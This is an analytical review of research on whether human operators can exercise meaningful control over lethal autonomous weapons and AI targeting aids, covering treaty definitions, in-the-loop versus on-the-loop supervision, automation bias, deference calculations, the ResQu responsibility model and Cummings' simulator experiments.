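# Behavioural Evidence on Human Control over Lethal Autonomous Weapons

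## What human control over autonomous weapons means and how it can be tested

A lethal autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets, including people, without further human action once someone has activated it. Navies have had guns and missiles that come close to this since the late 1970s, mainly for shooting down other missiles, and armies now use small drones with some of the same abilities. Many governments and humanitarian organisations want people to keep control over such weapons, and lawyers and diplomats argue about what that control has to consist of. Whether a person at a console can exercise it is a separate question. It is partly empirical, because the answer depends on attention, trust, time pressure and the sense of responsibility, which researchers can observe.

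Much of the research concerns AI decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that identifies, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. The weapon used may be an ordinary bomb. People often quote findings about this software as if they were about autonomous weapons, but they may not apply to them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

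States took years to agree on even a working description of an autonomous weapon. British military doctrine once used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand a commander's higher intent, a standard no existing weapon met. In 2012, the US Department of Defense adopted a functional definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

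The functional test prevailed in the Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group), which meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 version of the group's evolving draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, just before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record the understanding that the description covers whatever a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' purpose. He also distinguished between soldiers picking out a particular enemy formation themselves and soldiers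 giving the weapon a class of target and leaving it to determine which objects to hit. A weapon used in the second way stays within the description.

Capability is easier to define than to observe. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that hovers over an area, then flies into its target and explodes. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it without human supervision to attack militias the year before. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs every mission, but it had earlier advertised both manual and autonomous modes. An outsider examining the wreck of such a drone may be unable to tell which mode its crew had chosen.

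### Approving an attack and vetoing one

In a hypothetical case, a warship's air-defence gun is operating at night. The radar detects an object closing fast, and the software classifies it as an anti-ship missile. The officer at the console has eight seconds to respond.

If the officer is in the loop, the gun fires only after the officer looks at the track and presses the button to approve the attack. If the officer is watching another screen, freezes, or cannot decide, the eight seconds run out and the gun does not fire. A real missile may then hit the ship, but if the software has mistaken a civilian aircraft for a missile, its passengers live.

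If the same officer is on the loop, with the same radar picture and the same eight seconds, the gun will fire when the time runs out unless the officer stops it. A distracted officer no longer endangers the ship, because the gun fires anyway if the contact is a missile, but it also fires if the contact is an aircraft.

So inattention has opposite results under the two arrangements. An approver has to find a reason to attack, and a mistaken attack cannot go ahead without their consent. Under a supervisor, a mistaken attack goes ahead unless they find a reason, in the time available, to interrupt a machine that is usually right.

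The distinction is less clear in real systems. In the French Crotale air-defence system, as Bode describes it, software automates detection and tracking, and the operator has a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor. Bode counts this operator as on the loop, although overriding the choice of sensor is a narrower power than stopping the shot. Some weapons need neither approval nor supervision once they are in the air. Israel's Harpy, a munition that searches for enemy radars, can circle an area for hours and attack what it finds. Any human control over it lies in the decisions people make before launch.

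The two terms also describe only how the weapon works, not what the operator is thinking. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is formally in the loop, but in practice the weapon attacks whatever the software picks.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate with a series of papers from 2013 onwards. It argued that the law should require such control over each individual attack. The idea caught on with governments that had no interest in a ban, because it was easy to grasp without technical knowledge and let negotiators set aside the intractable problem of where automation ends and autonomy begins. Its vagueness also helped, because states could endorse it without agreeing on what made control "meaningful", and they still do not agree. Most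 of its supporters broadly take it to mean that people must have enough understanding of an attack, and enough time and authority over it, to judge it and answer for it.

The United States had already set a different standard in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which tells designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. According to Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, American officials avoided "control" because they thought it suggested a tool in need of constant human input. The US delegation in Geneva argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". On this view, people can also exercise judgement when they design, test and program a weapon that then acts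 by itself.

The button example is a good objection to more than the word "control", because it shows that adding a human approver does not guarantee human judgement. But it doesn't show that judgement exercised months earlier by engineers and testers can replace assessing the particular target. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that the directive itself falls back on direct control when a weapon cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions. The weapon should then break off or seek the operator's input.

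By 2025 the CCW expert group had moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in its last week of talks it argued over the order of the nouns. An unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the delegates' reasons. Israel wanted "control and human judgement", because the older phrase was easy to read as imposing a duty of ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway also objected, arguing that people must be able to apply the outcome of their judgements to the weapon, and that a single determination before activation would not always be enough, since circumstances change.

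The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did not side fully with either camp. In its reading, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Fighters need control over the effects to meet their legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

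Israel's preferred order seems to have prevailed. When the chair presented the report afterwards, he or she spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states have since agreed only to keep talking. The older phrase is still used outside the negotiating text. The ICRC used it in the title of a November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, has said it can accept either wording. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) held that "the characterization is more important than the specific term".

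That seems right, and part of the characterisation is a question of fact. Singapore's delegate told the September session that when an air-defence weapon has seconds to respond, a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. The American remark about reflexive button-pressing is also a claim about how people behave, and both claims can be settled without a treaty.

### Five questions that an experiment can ask

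*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on two conditions for such control from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under the "tracking" condition, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or works with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do. The supervisor of a self-driving car who does not know the traffic rules does not meet this condition.

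These are conditions for designers, and nobody can measure them directly in an operator. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's policy, lists conditions that are closer to testable, including a predictable and transparent machine, a user who understands it in context, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Adding the American point about judgement turns the standard into five questions about the person.

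1. Does the person understand the machine? Researchers can ask operators to predict how a system will behave in a situation they have not met before, then compare the predictions with what it does. Bode argues that automation has made air-defence systems harder for their operators to follow, and so easier to misread.
2. Does the person notice its errors? An experimenter can plant wrong classifications and count how many participants catch them, and how soon. The error rate matters here. A machine that goes wrong on every third trial keeps people alert in a way that a weapon with one failure a year does not.
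3. Does the person have time to act? In air defence, Bode writes, the time to authorise an attack or refuse it is often a couple of seconds. That is enough to press a button. It may not be enough to find out whether the target is an airliner, and an experiment can shorten the deadline step by step to see when decisions stop depending on the evidence.
4. Does the person act on their own judgement? The usual method is to record an answer, show the machine's advice, and ask again. A change of answer after advice counts as switching, and it is the main behavioural measure in the experiments on advice.
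5. Does the person feel responsible, and bear responsibility? Questionnaires can reach the feeling. Some researchers suspect that a machine standing between a person and an act creates a moral buffer, a felt distance from the consequences. Who bears responsibility depends on law and rank, and no questionnaire settles that.

A bad answer to one question can mean that a person lacks control, even if the answers to the rest are good. An officer who understands the weapon perfectly but has only half a second to stop it does not control it in any useful sense. The responsibility an operator feels can also differ from the responsibility they bear, as when they take the blame for an attack they had no means of preventing. To avoid this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

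If researchers put the questions only to the person at the console, they miss control that was exercised earlier. A commander who restricts a weapon to a stretch of empty sea for twenty minutes has already exercised a good deal of control. The relevant test would then be whether the commander can foresee what the weapon will do there.

### Trusting a machine too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a "rocket launcher" although the video plainly shows a lorry full of furniture. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a radar operator sees an odd track heading for the base and does nothing.

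These terms suit a person who receives advice or alerts better than a supervisor who holds a veto. A supervisor who lets a mistaken attack proceed has accepted a wrong classification, which resembles a commission error, but has done so by not intervening, which resembles an omission error.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. A gunner who once saw the identification software mislabel a friendly vehicle might ignore the software from then on and hit more friendly vehicles as a result. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a machine to the degree that it is dependable in the task at hand. A crew with calibrated trust might let its system engage missiles over open ocean, where it has tested well, but check each track by hand near a civilian airport.

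The ICRC post describes uncritical trust in computers as a consistent finding. Aversion is a reason not to assume such trust in every setting, and it also complicates measurement. If software is right about 95 targets in 100 and an operator agrees with it 95 times, the operator may have caught all five errors, or may have accepted all five and rejected five correct identifications. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases, so it is of little use unless the researcher knows when the operator agreed. The rate of switching has the same weakness, since a sensible person switches when the advice is good. The more informative experiments therefore control whether the advice is right, or make it random so that it deserves no weight.

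### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers cannot run controlled trials of live attacks, so they use substitutes. The first is theory, much of it from aviation and industrial control rooms, where people have supervised automatic systems for decades. Theory can explain why a supervisor might fail, but not how often this would happen with a particular weapon.

In simulator studies, participants operate a mock-up of a drone station or missile battery while the experimenter varies the degree of automation. These studies come closest to the supervisor's actual task, but they tend to be small, and participants know that nobody will die. In simpler experiments on target identification, a participant looks at an image, decides whether it shows an enemy, and sees advice from a machine. These experiments can recruit hundreds of people, and because the experimenter randomly assigns the advice,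 they can show that it caused participants to change their minds. Members of the public are the easiest to recruit. Cadets and soldiers provide better evidence of how soldiers behave, but they are still judging images on a screen. Surveys can reach more of the armed forces, but they record what people say they would trust, which may differ from what they do when they have only seconds to decide.

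Evidence from real weapons has the opposite strengths. Accident investigators examine real crews under real threat, but they start from disasters and rarely know how many similar engagements went well. Bode's analysis of air defence, for example, rests on five events: the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003. These cases can show how control breaks down, but not how often. Wartime reporting covers the newest systems but is the hardest evidence to check, because it relies heavily on anonymous sources and on armies with reasons to deny or boast.

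In most of the studies, a machine gives advice and nothing happens until a person decides. Few studies put a person in charge of a weapon that will attack unless they stop it, and most of those use simulators. The advice studies therefore apply most directly to AI decision-support systems and to weapons that wait for approval. Applying them to a person with a veto requires a further argument about how people's attention changes when they only watch a machine do the work.

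## Why supervising a machine is hard and when deferring to it is right

Psychologists were studying people who watch machines long before diplomats took up autonomous weapons. Much of the theory starts from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She described how, once designers have automated everything they can, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong. A person on the loop, who lets a weapon attack unless something looks wrong, has much the same job. An approver's job is formally different, but an approver who has just seen a hundred good recommendations in a row is, in effect, also watching a machine.

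### How supervision fails

Bainbridge, drawing on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. The usual remedy is an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

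A person who is wide awake can also fail to check the machine. Researchers call this complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as monitoring an automated system too little, with failures as a result. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. It is less clear whether their minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested the hypothesis that more reliable automation makes people's minds wander more, and found no such link. It had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and people may stop checking without daydreaming.

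The supervisor also loses track of the situation. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a running picture of it, made up more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in at once, like the officer with eight seconds to stop a ship's gun, has no such picture and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

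Checking also takes effort, and supervisors usually have other things to do. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models in which people's attention to a piece of information depends on how much they expect to gain from it and how much effort it takes to get. It may therefore be sensible for an officer to stop double-checking a classifier that is nearly always right and watch a second radar screen instead.

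Skill at the task fades more slowly. A supervisor takes over when something is already wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual from someone who is short of practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which the next generation would not have. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this problem by assuming that people learn from the machine's failures but forget as time passes. In that model, a radiology department with a very good AI would need its doctors to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the machine, just to preserve their unaided skill. The figure drops to about two in three if people learn half as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. Either way, a crew that rarely sees a real missile will have to get most of its practice in a simulator.

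Strauch (2017), an accident investigator, reviewed the subject about 35 years after Bainbridge and judged that the issues she raised were still unresolved.

### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

Greater reliability makes most of this worse, because supervisors see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them. People searching for something rare also become more inclined to say it isn't there, so they miss a larger share of the cases that do occur. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies the effect in people looking for abnormal blood cells and treats it as a systematic bias, not noise that averages out. If that holds for weapons, a second supervisor would help less than one might hope, because both would be inclined to say nothing is wrong.

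The errors that remain may also be the plausible ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Many had checked the work, but with generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Programming is very different from interpreting radar tracks, and no participant had to decide within seconds. Still, the study suggests that a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked well.

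Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, worked out how this affects a person's incentives. Suppose the machine errs with probability ε and the person, by making an effort, catches a share c of its errors. Final accuracy is then 1 − ε(1 − c). Raising c from zero to a half adds five percentage points when ε is 10%, but only half a point when ε is 1%, so an employer who pays for correct answers has to offer about ten times as much for the same effort in the second case. Yin and colleagues proved that the cost of such linear payment grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, and that the cost of any scheme based only on observed accuracy grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

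As a machine makes fewer errors, each check becomes less likely to prevent a mistaken attack, which weakens any motive for checking that depends on results. This applies to soldiers even though they are not paid for each correct target, but dread of killing civilians may keep some of them checking when money would not.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and rewarding people for catching them, so that the reward depends on how many errors the employer plants. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling operators that some errors are planted may avoid that problem, but such tests would be awkward in a weapon that fires unless stopped. A separate safeguard would have to block the shot whenever the supervisor missed a planted error, and a supervisor who knew about the safeguard might mistake a real error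 for a test.

Using a worse machine is also only a limited solution. In an experiment with recruiters described by Harvard D3, a research institute, people with an AI they knew to be about 75% accurate outperformed people whose AI was about 85% accurate, apparently because they spent longer on each application. But according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid may leave people worse off than having none once its reliability falls below roughly 70 to 75%. In the research covered by *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

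### When a person should defer

Bainbridge also identified a problem that greater alertness would not solve. Engineers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. She called this an "impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how it can be good enough to check it. The operator should therefore sometimes defer to the computer, and simple probability can be used to work out when.

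Suppose an object is either a military vehicle or a civilian one. The person identifies it correctly with probability p and the machine with probability q, and their errors are independent. Now they disagree. With only two options, exactly one of them is right. The person is right and the machine wrong with probability p(1−q), and the reverse happens with probability (1−p)q. So, given that they disagree, the probability that the person is right is

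p(1−q) / [p(1−q) + (1−p)q]

This falls below one half only when q exceeds p. In that case, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should switch to the machine's answer. Otherwise, they should keep their own.

If a person is right 72% of the time and the machine is no better than a coin toss (q = 0.5), the formula gives a probability of 0.36/0.50, or 0.72, that the person is right when the two disagree. The machine's advice carries no information, so it should not change the person's confidence. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.072/0.324, or 0.22. In 1,000 such cases the two will disagree 324 times and the person will be right in only 72 of them, so insisting on their own answer is a mistake, even if it looks independent-minded.

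A person who follows the benchmark with the better machine will adopt its answer at every disagreement and be right 90% of the time, the same as the machine alone. To improve on the machine, the person has to know something about the particular case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example in which one object in five is a real signal, and a machine that is better than the operator on average raises an alarm. The alarm alone puts the chance of a real signal at 72%, while the operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two gives about 8%, so the operator should overrule the machine.

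A person can also be right to hold fire even when they are probably wrong about the object. Say the machine with q = 0.9 classifies an object as a target and the person with p = 0.72 thinks it is civilian. If both kinds of object are equally common and equally hard to recognise, the odds are 3.5 to 1 that the object is a target. Anyone who considers a mistaken attack more than 3.5 times as bad as a missed target should still not attack.

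The officer and the software are unlikely to make independent errors when they are looking at the same radar track. The rule to switch when q exceeds p still holds if their errors are related, but agreement becomes less reassuring. With independent errors, the two judges in the example agree 676 times in 1,000 and are both wrong in 28 of those cases, about 4%. If the person is wrong whenever the machine is, they agree 820 times and are both wrong in 100, about 12%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled people who overlook this overlap and count the shared evidence twice. In the model, a weak AI leaves such people worse off than no AI when the overlap is moderate. When the overlap is high, it is always better to let either the person or the machine decide alone.

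Finally, the person has to know q, and q has to hold where the weapon is used. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A classifier with 90% accuracy on a test range could be far less accurate in a town its designers never considered, and the supervisor may have no way to tell.

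People do not seem to do this kind of calculation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen, saw a machine's estimate, and answered again. The model that best described most of them was a plain average of the two estimates. Averaging is a decent rule for quantities, but it does not work for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to attack a lorry. The benchmark also applies only if the person with the veto has formed their own view, and a supervisor who has not looked at the target has none.

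### Good outcomes without much control

Better software can reduce mistaken attacks even as human supervision gets worse. In a hypothetical example, software recommends 100 targets, 10 of them wrongly, and the human reviewer catches 30% of the errors, so seven mistaken attacks go ahead. The army then buys software that makes only 2 errors in 100. The reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 10% of them, but mistaken attacks still fall to 1.8 on average.

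Anyone on the ground should prefer the second arrangement. Yet the reviewer used to prevent three mistaken attacks in every 100 recommendations and now prevents one in every 500. Almost all the improvement came from the software, which would have let through only 2 errors without a reviewer. An army that cited the drop in mistaken attacks as proof of effective human control would be crediting the reviewer with an improvement made mostly by the engineers.

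More reliable software does not always reduce mistaken attacks. If it had made 8 errors instead of 2, and the reviewer had still caught only 10%, 7.2 would have gone ahead, slightly more than the 7 with the less reliable software. Even at 2 errors per 100 targets, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from 7 to 18 if the army uses the better software to pick 1,000 targets where it used to pick 100.

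### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on the person's part. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, use "responsibility" in a causal sense: the share of a system's behaviour that comes from the person alone, averaged over many cases. They borrow their measure from information theory. Let Z be what happens to a detected object (attacked or not) and Y the machine's classification of it. Then

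Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the system will attack, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. The score is 0 if the classification removes all the uncertainty, which means the person contributed nothing, and 1 if it removes none.

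Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrides one label in ten, equally often in each direction. Once the label is known, 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the operator's decision remains, so the operator's share is 47%. If the operator overrides only one label in a hundred, the share is 8%.

For an autonomous weapon, Douer and Meyer calculate the person's share from four inputs: how common real targets are, how well the person can tell targets from other objects, how well the machine can, and how the person and the machine's designers weigh right and wrong outcomes. They measure the ability to tell objects apart as the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average for non-targets. If the person and the designers weigh outcomes the same way, the person's share falls below 20% when the machine's figure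 is more than double the person's, and is close to zero when it is three times as high.

The operator in this model makes the final decision on every attack. The operator's share is still small because a rational operator who classifies targets less accurately than the machine relies on it, as the benchmark recommends, so the decisions follow the machine's classifications. An operator who weighs a mistaken attack very differently from the designers should rely less on even a much better machine, and the share can then rise to 40 or 50%.

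Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students, who classified rectangles as "intact" or "defective" by their length. In one group, the task was so hard that a person working alone could expect to get about 69% right. At one stage, this group had an aid that was right 87% of the time. According to the model, they should have contributed 12% to the decisions, but they contributed 46% and did worse than if they had copied the aid. Their own sense of how much they had contributed roughly followed the measured share.

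### Objections to the measure

That result points to the most basic problem with using the score to measure meaningful human control. The score rises when operators act more independently of the machine, whether or not their decisions improve, so an operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%.

The model also leaves out time. For Douer and Meyer, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share, because the same information passes between person and machine in both cases. They say this holds only if time is ignored. It no longer holds once the operator can be distracted or too slow, like the officer at the ship's gun. The model also assumes that people perform consistently and use the machine's output perfectly, which excludes the failures of attention that worried Bainbridge. The low shares it predicts are therefore those of an ideal operator.

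Douer and Meyer accepted in 2023 that an average cannot determine who was to blame for one attack. For single events, they proposed measuring the person's share in forming the information behind the decision and how reasonable the decision was given what the person knew. The operator who overruled the better machine has a 79% share in forming the information, and the decision counts as fully reasonable even if the object turns out to have been a real signal. These measures seem much closer to what an inquiry would need, though it would have to reconstruct the operator's observations and priorities to calculate them.

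Philosophers and psychologists also use other standards of responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) studied how people's judgements of responsibility for a joint outcome depend on whether each agent's action made the difference or was needed. By that standard, an approver is pivotal to every attack, even with a statistical share near zero, because the weapon would not have fired without the approval. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) extends this to the commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off, so the condition of control is met and blame is possible.

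That argument is too broad on its own, because it would also cover a commander whom the manufacturer had deceived about what the weapon does. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, starts from the common view that moral responsibility also requires some awareness of the possible moral consequences. An entropy ratio does not measure that awareness. A tired operator who trusts good software can have the same low score as one who knows the software is faulty and approves everything anyway.

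Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise a related family of measures for blaming whoever contributes most. They ask instead whether a person deciding alone would have avoided the error. If so, and the machine never referred the case to anyone, they hold the machine and whoever designed its rules for asking for help responsible. Assigning responsibility to a machine is contentious, but including the designer fills a gap in the ResQu calculation for weapons, which begins when the weapon detects an object. The engineer who set the weapon's threshold and the commander who chose where to switch it on affect the calculation's inputs, but it assigns neither of them a share of responsibility.

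## Simulator experiments on supervising weapons and drones

The Responsibility Quantification model leaves out time and distraction. A simulator can include both, because events arrive whether or not the participants are ready. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, ran much of the early research on weapons at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In her best-known experiment, on Tomahawk cruise missiles, participants worked on paper and did not have to approve or veto anything. People in the treaty debate have nevertheless used it as evidence about how humans approve a computer's choice of target.

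### The Tomahawk experiment

Earlier Tomahawk missiles flew to targets that planners had set before launch. The US Navy wanted a version that an operator could redirect in flight, and it foresaw strikes with as many as 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, someone would have to decide which missile to divert.

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, of the University of Virginia, wanted to know how much of that decision to automate. They used a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it suggests options. At level 5, which corresponds to a human in the loop, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, which corresponds to a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a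 set time.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment at the low end of this scale. Sixty-four engineering students took part, after six others had failed a qualifying quiz. They trained for about an hour and a half, then solved two retargeting problems each. The experimenters briefed them aloud, projected a map in the classroom and handed out a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets along the top. Numbers in the grid showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to decide. Participants circled their choice while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch.

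For one of the two problems, the grid also ranked the candidate missiles, marking the best fit with a black circle and a poor fit with a white one. The ranking was wrong for half of the participants, because the algorithm could not take into account a piece of intelligence they had.

Participants decided faster with a ranking than without one (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). Those with a wrong ranking took no longer than those with a correct one. Having a ranking made no significant difference to how often participants chose correctly (p = 0.222), but those with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a correct one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart, so exact error rates are not available.

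Automation bias would produce this result, but other explanations remain. People with the wrong ranking also had extra information to weigh, so their problem may have been harder whatever the computer recommended. The published tests do not compare them with people who received the same intelligence but no ranking. The McNemar test is also an odd choice, because it compares paired answers from the same people and each participant seems to have seen only one kind of ranking. Cummings and Guerlain themselves wrote that the accuracy results did not establish cause and effect.

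Later writers have been less careful with this evidence. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey, writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, cites a later article by Cummings for what is apparently the same experiment. He uses it to reject any arrangement in which a person approves a target the computer has picked. But the students chose from a ranked list, which Sharkey treats as a separate kind of control and considers potentially acceptable if the operator has time to deliberate. He also rejects a short veto period, relying on the psychology of fast thinking and on accidents with the Patriot air-defence system, but cites no experiment on vetoes.

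### Missiles on a screen

A later Navy simulator did test people in real time. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports on 42 Navy personnel who used two screens to monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them when orders changed. Workload rose with the number of missiles, and at 16 both performance and awareness of the situation got worse.

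Cummings had added a chat window to measure how much attention operators had to spare. Questions from a superior appeared in it, and slower answers presumably meant a busier operator. She told participants repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that the chat was their least important task. Many still answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting. Participants who were still typing ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to have lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29, or about 8% of the variation in scores). Cummings had not planned this analysis, and weaker operators may simply have been more likely both to keep typing and to score poorly.

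Still, ten seconds is longer than the officer in the earlier example had to stop a ship's gun. A message from headquarters can make a supervisor miss the chance to veto, even one who is neither bored nor too trusting.

### A veto over four armed drones

The closest of these experiments to on-the-loop control, reported in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, involved four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people with drone, military or pilot experience, including students, reserve officer trainees and serving personnel. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant ran two half-hour missions at about four times real speed. One mission contained 7 unexpected events and the other 13, often in clusters.

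The researchers divided participants into four groups of three. The first three groups armed and fired every weapon by hand. The first group saw a table of times, the second a coloured timeline, and the third a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. For the fourth group, the drones armed and fired by themselves, but up to 30 seconds before each action a box appeared in which the operator could veto it.

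Occasionally a chat message, sent with a sound, removed a target from the list. An operator who missed or forgot the message could then destroy a target the commander had ordered spared. Each participant had about three chances to make this error in the busy mission and two in the quiet one, depending on where they had sent their drones.

Together they destroyed eight wrong targets. Seven were in the busy mission, out of roughly 36 chances, and one was in the quiet mission, out of roughly 24. Workload had a significant effect (p = 0.034), but the veto did not. A technical report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), gives a p-value of 0.878 for the difference between the four groups.

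Even so, Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the veto group showed signs of automation bias, because it destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups that had timelines and fired by hand. Their own data cast doubt on this, because the group that fired by hand from a plain table also made more of these errors than those two groups. Its members fired at cancelled targets themselves, so they had not left the decision to a machine. More likely they never took in the message cancelling the target, and the same could be true of the veto group.

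The experiment had only three people in each group, and each group had about nine chances for error in the busy mission. By a standard power calculation, a study would need about 200 independent chances in each group to have an 80% probability of detecting a rise in wrongful attacks from 10% to 20%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way, whether one reads the null result as a sign that a veto is safe or the raw counts as a sign that it is dangerous.

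In the busy mission, the veto group also scored significantly higher overall than the group with workload warnings (p = 0.032), and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. Observers rated its members best at understanding what was happening, but no better at anticipating what would come next. The researchers had planned to measure this with questions in the chat window, but dropped those answers when they did not match the observers' ratings.

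However, people with a veto took about as long to answer chat messages as those who did everything by hand from the table, and longer than the timeline groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people with a veto had to work harder mentally to keep up with events they were not directing. If so, giving operators a veto to free them for other duties may free less of their attention than an army expects.

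The technical report also breaks down the drones' waiting time by cause. In the busy mission, 72% of it came from operators not realising that a drone needed them, and only 11% from drones queuing while the operator dealt with another. Time lost to not noticing correlated at −0.89 with the performance score, partly because a missed target both lowered the score and added to the waiting time. The breakdown is still useful for designing a veto, because a faster button doesn't help operators who don't realise they should press it.

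### Is approval safer than a veto?

Requiring an operator's approval, which human-factors researchers call "management by consent", should protect against inattention. But results differ on how much it helps in the few experiments that compared it with giving the operator a veto, or "management by exception".

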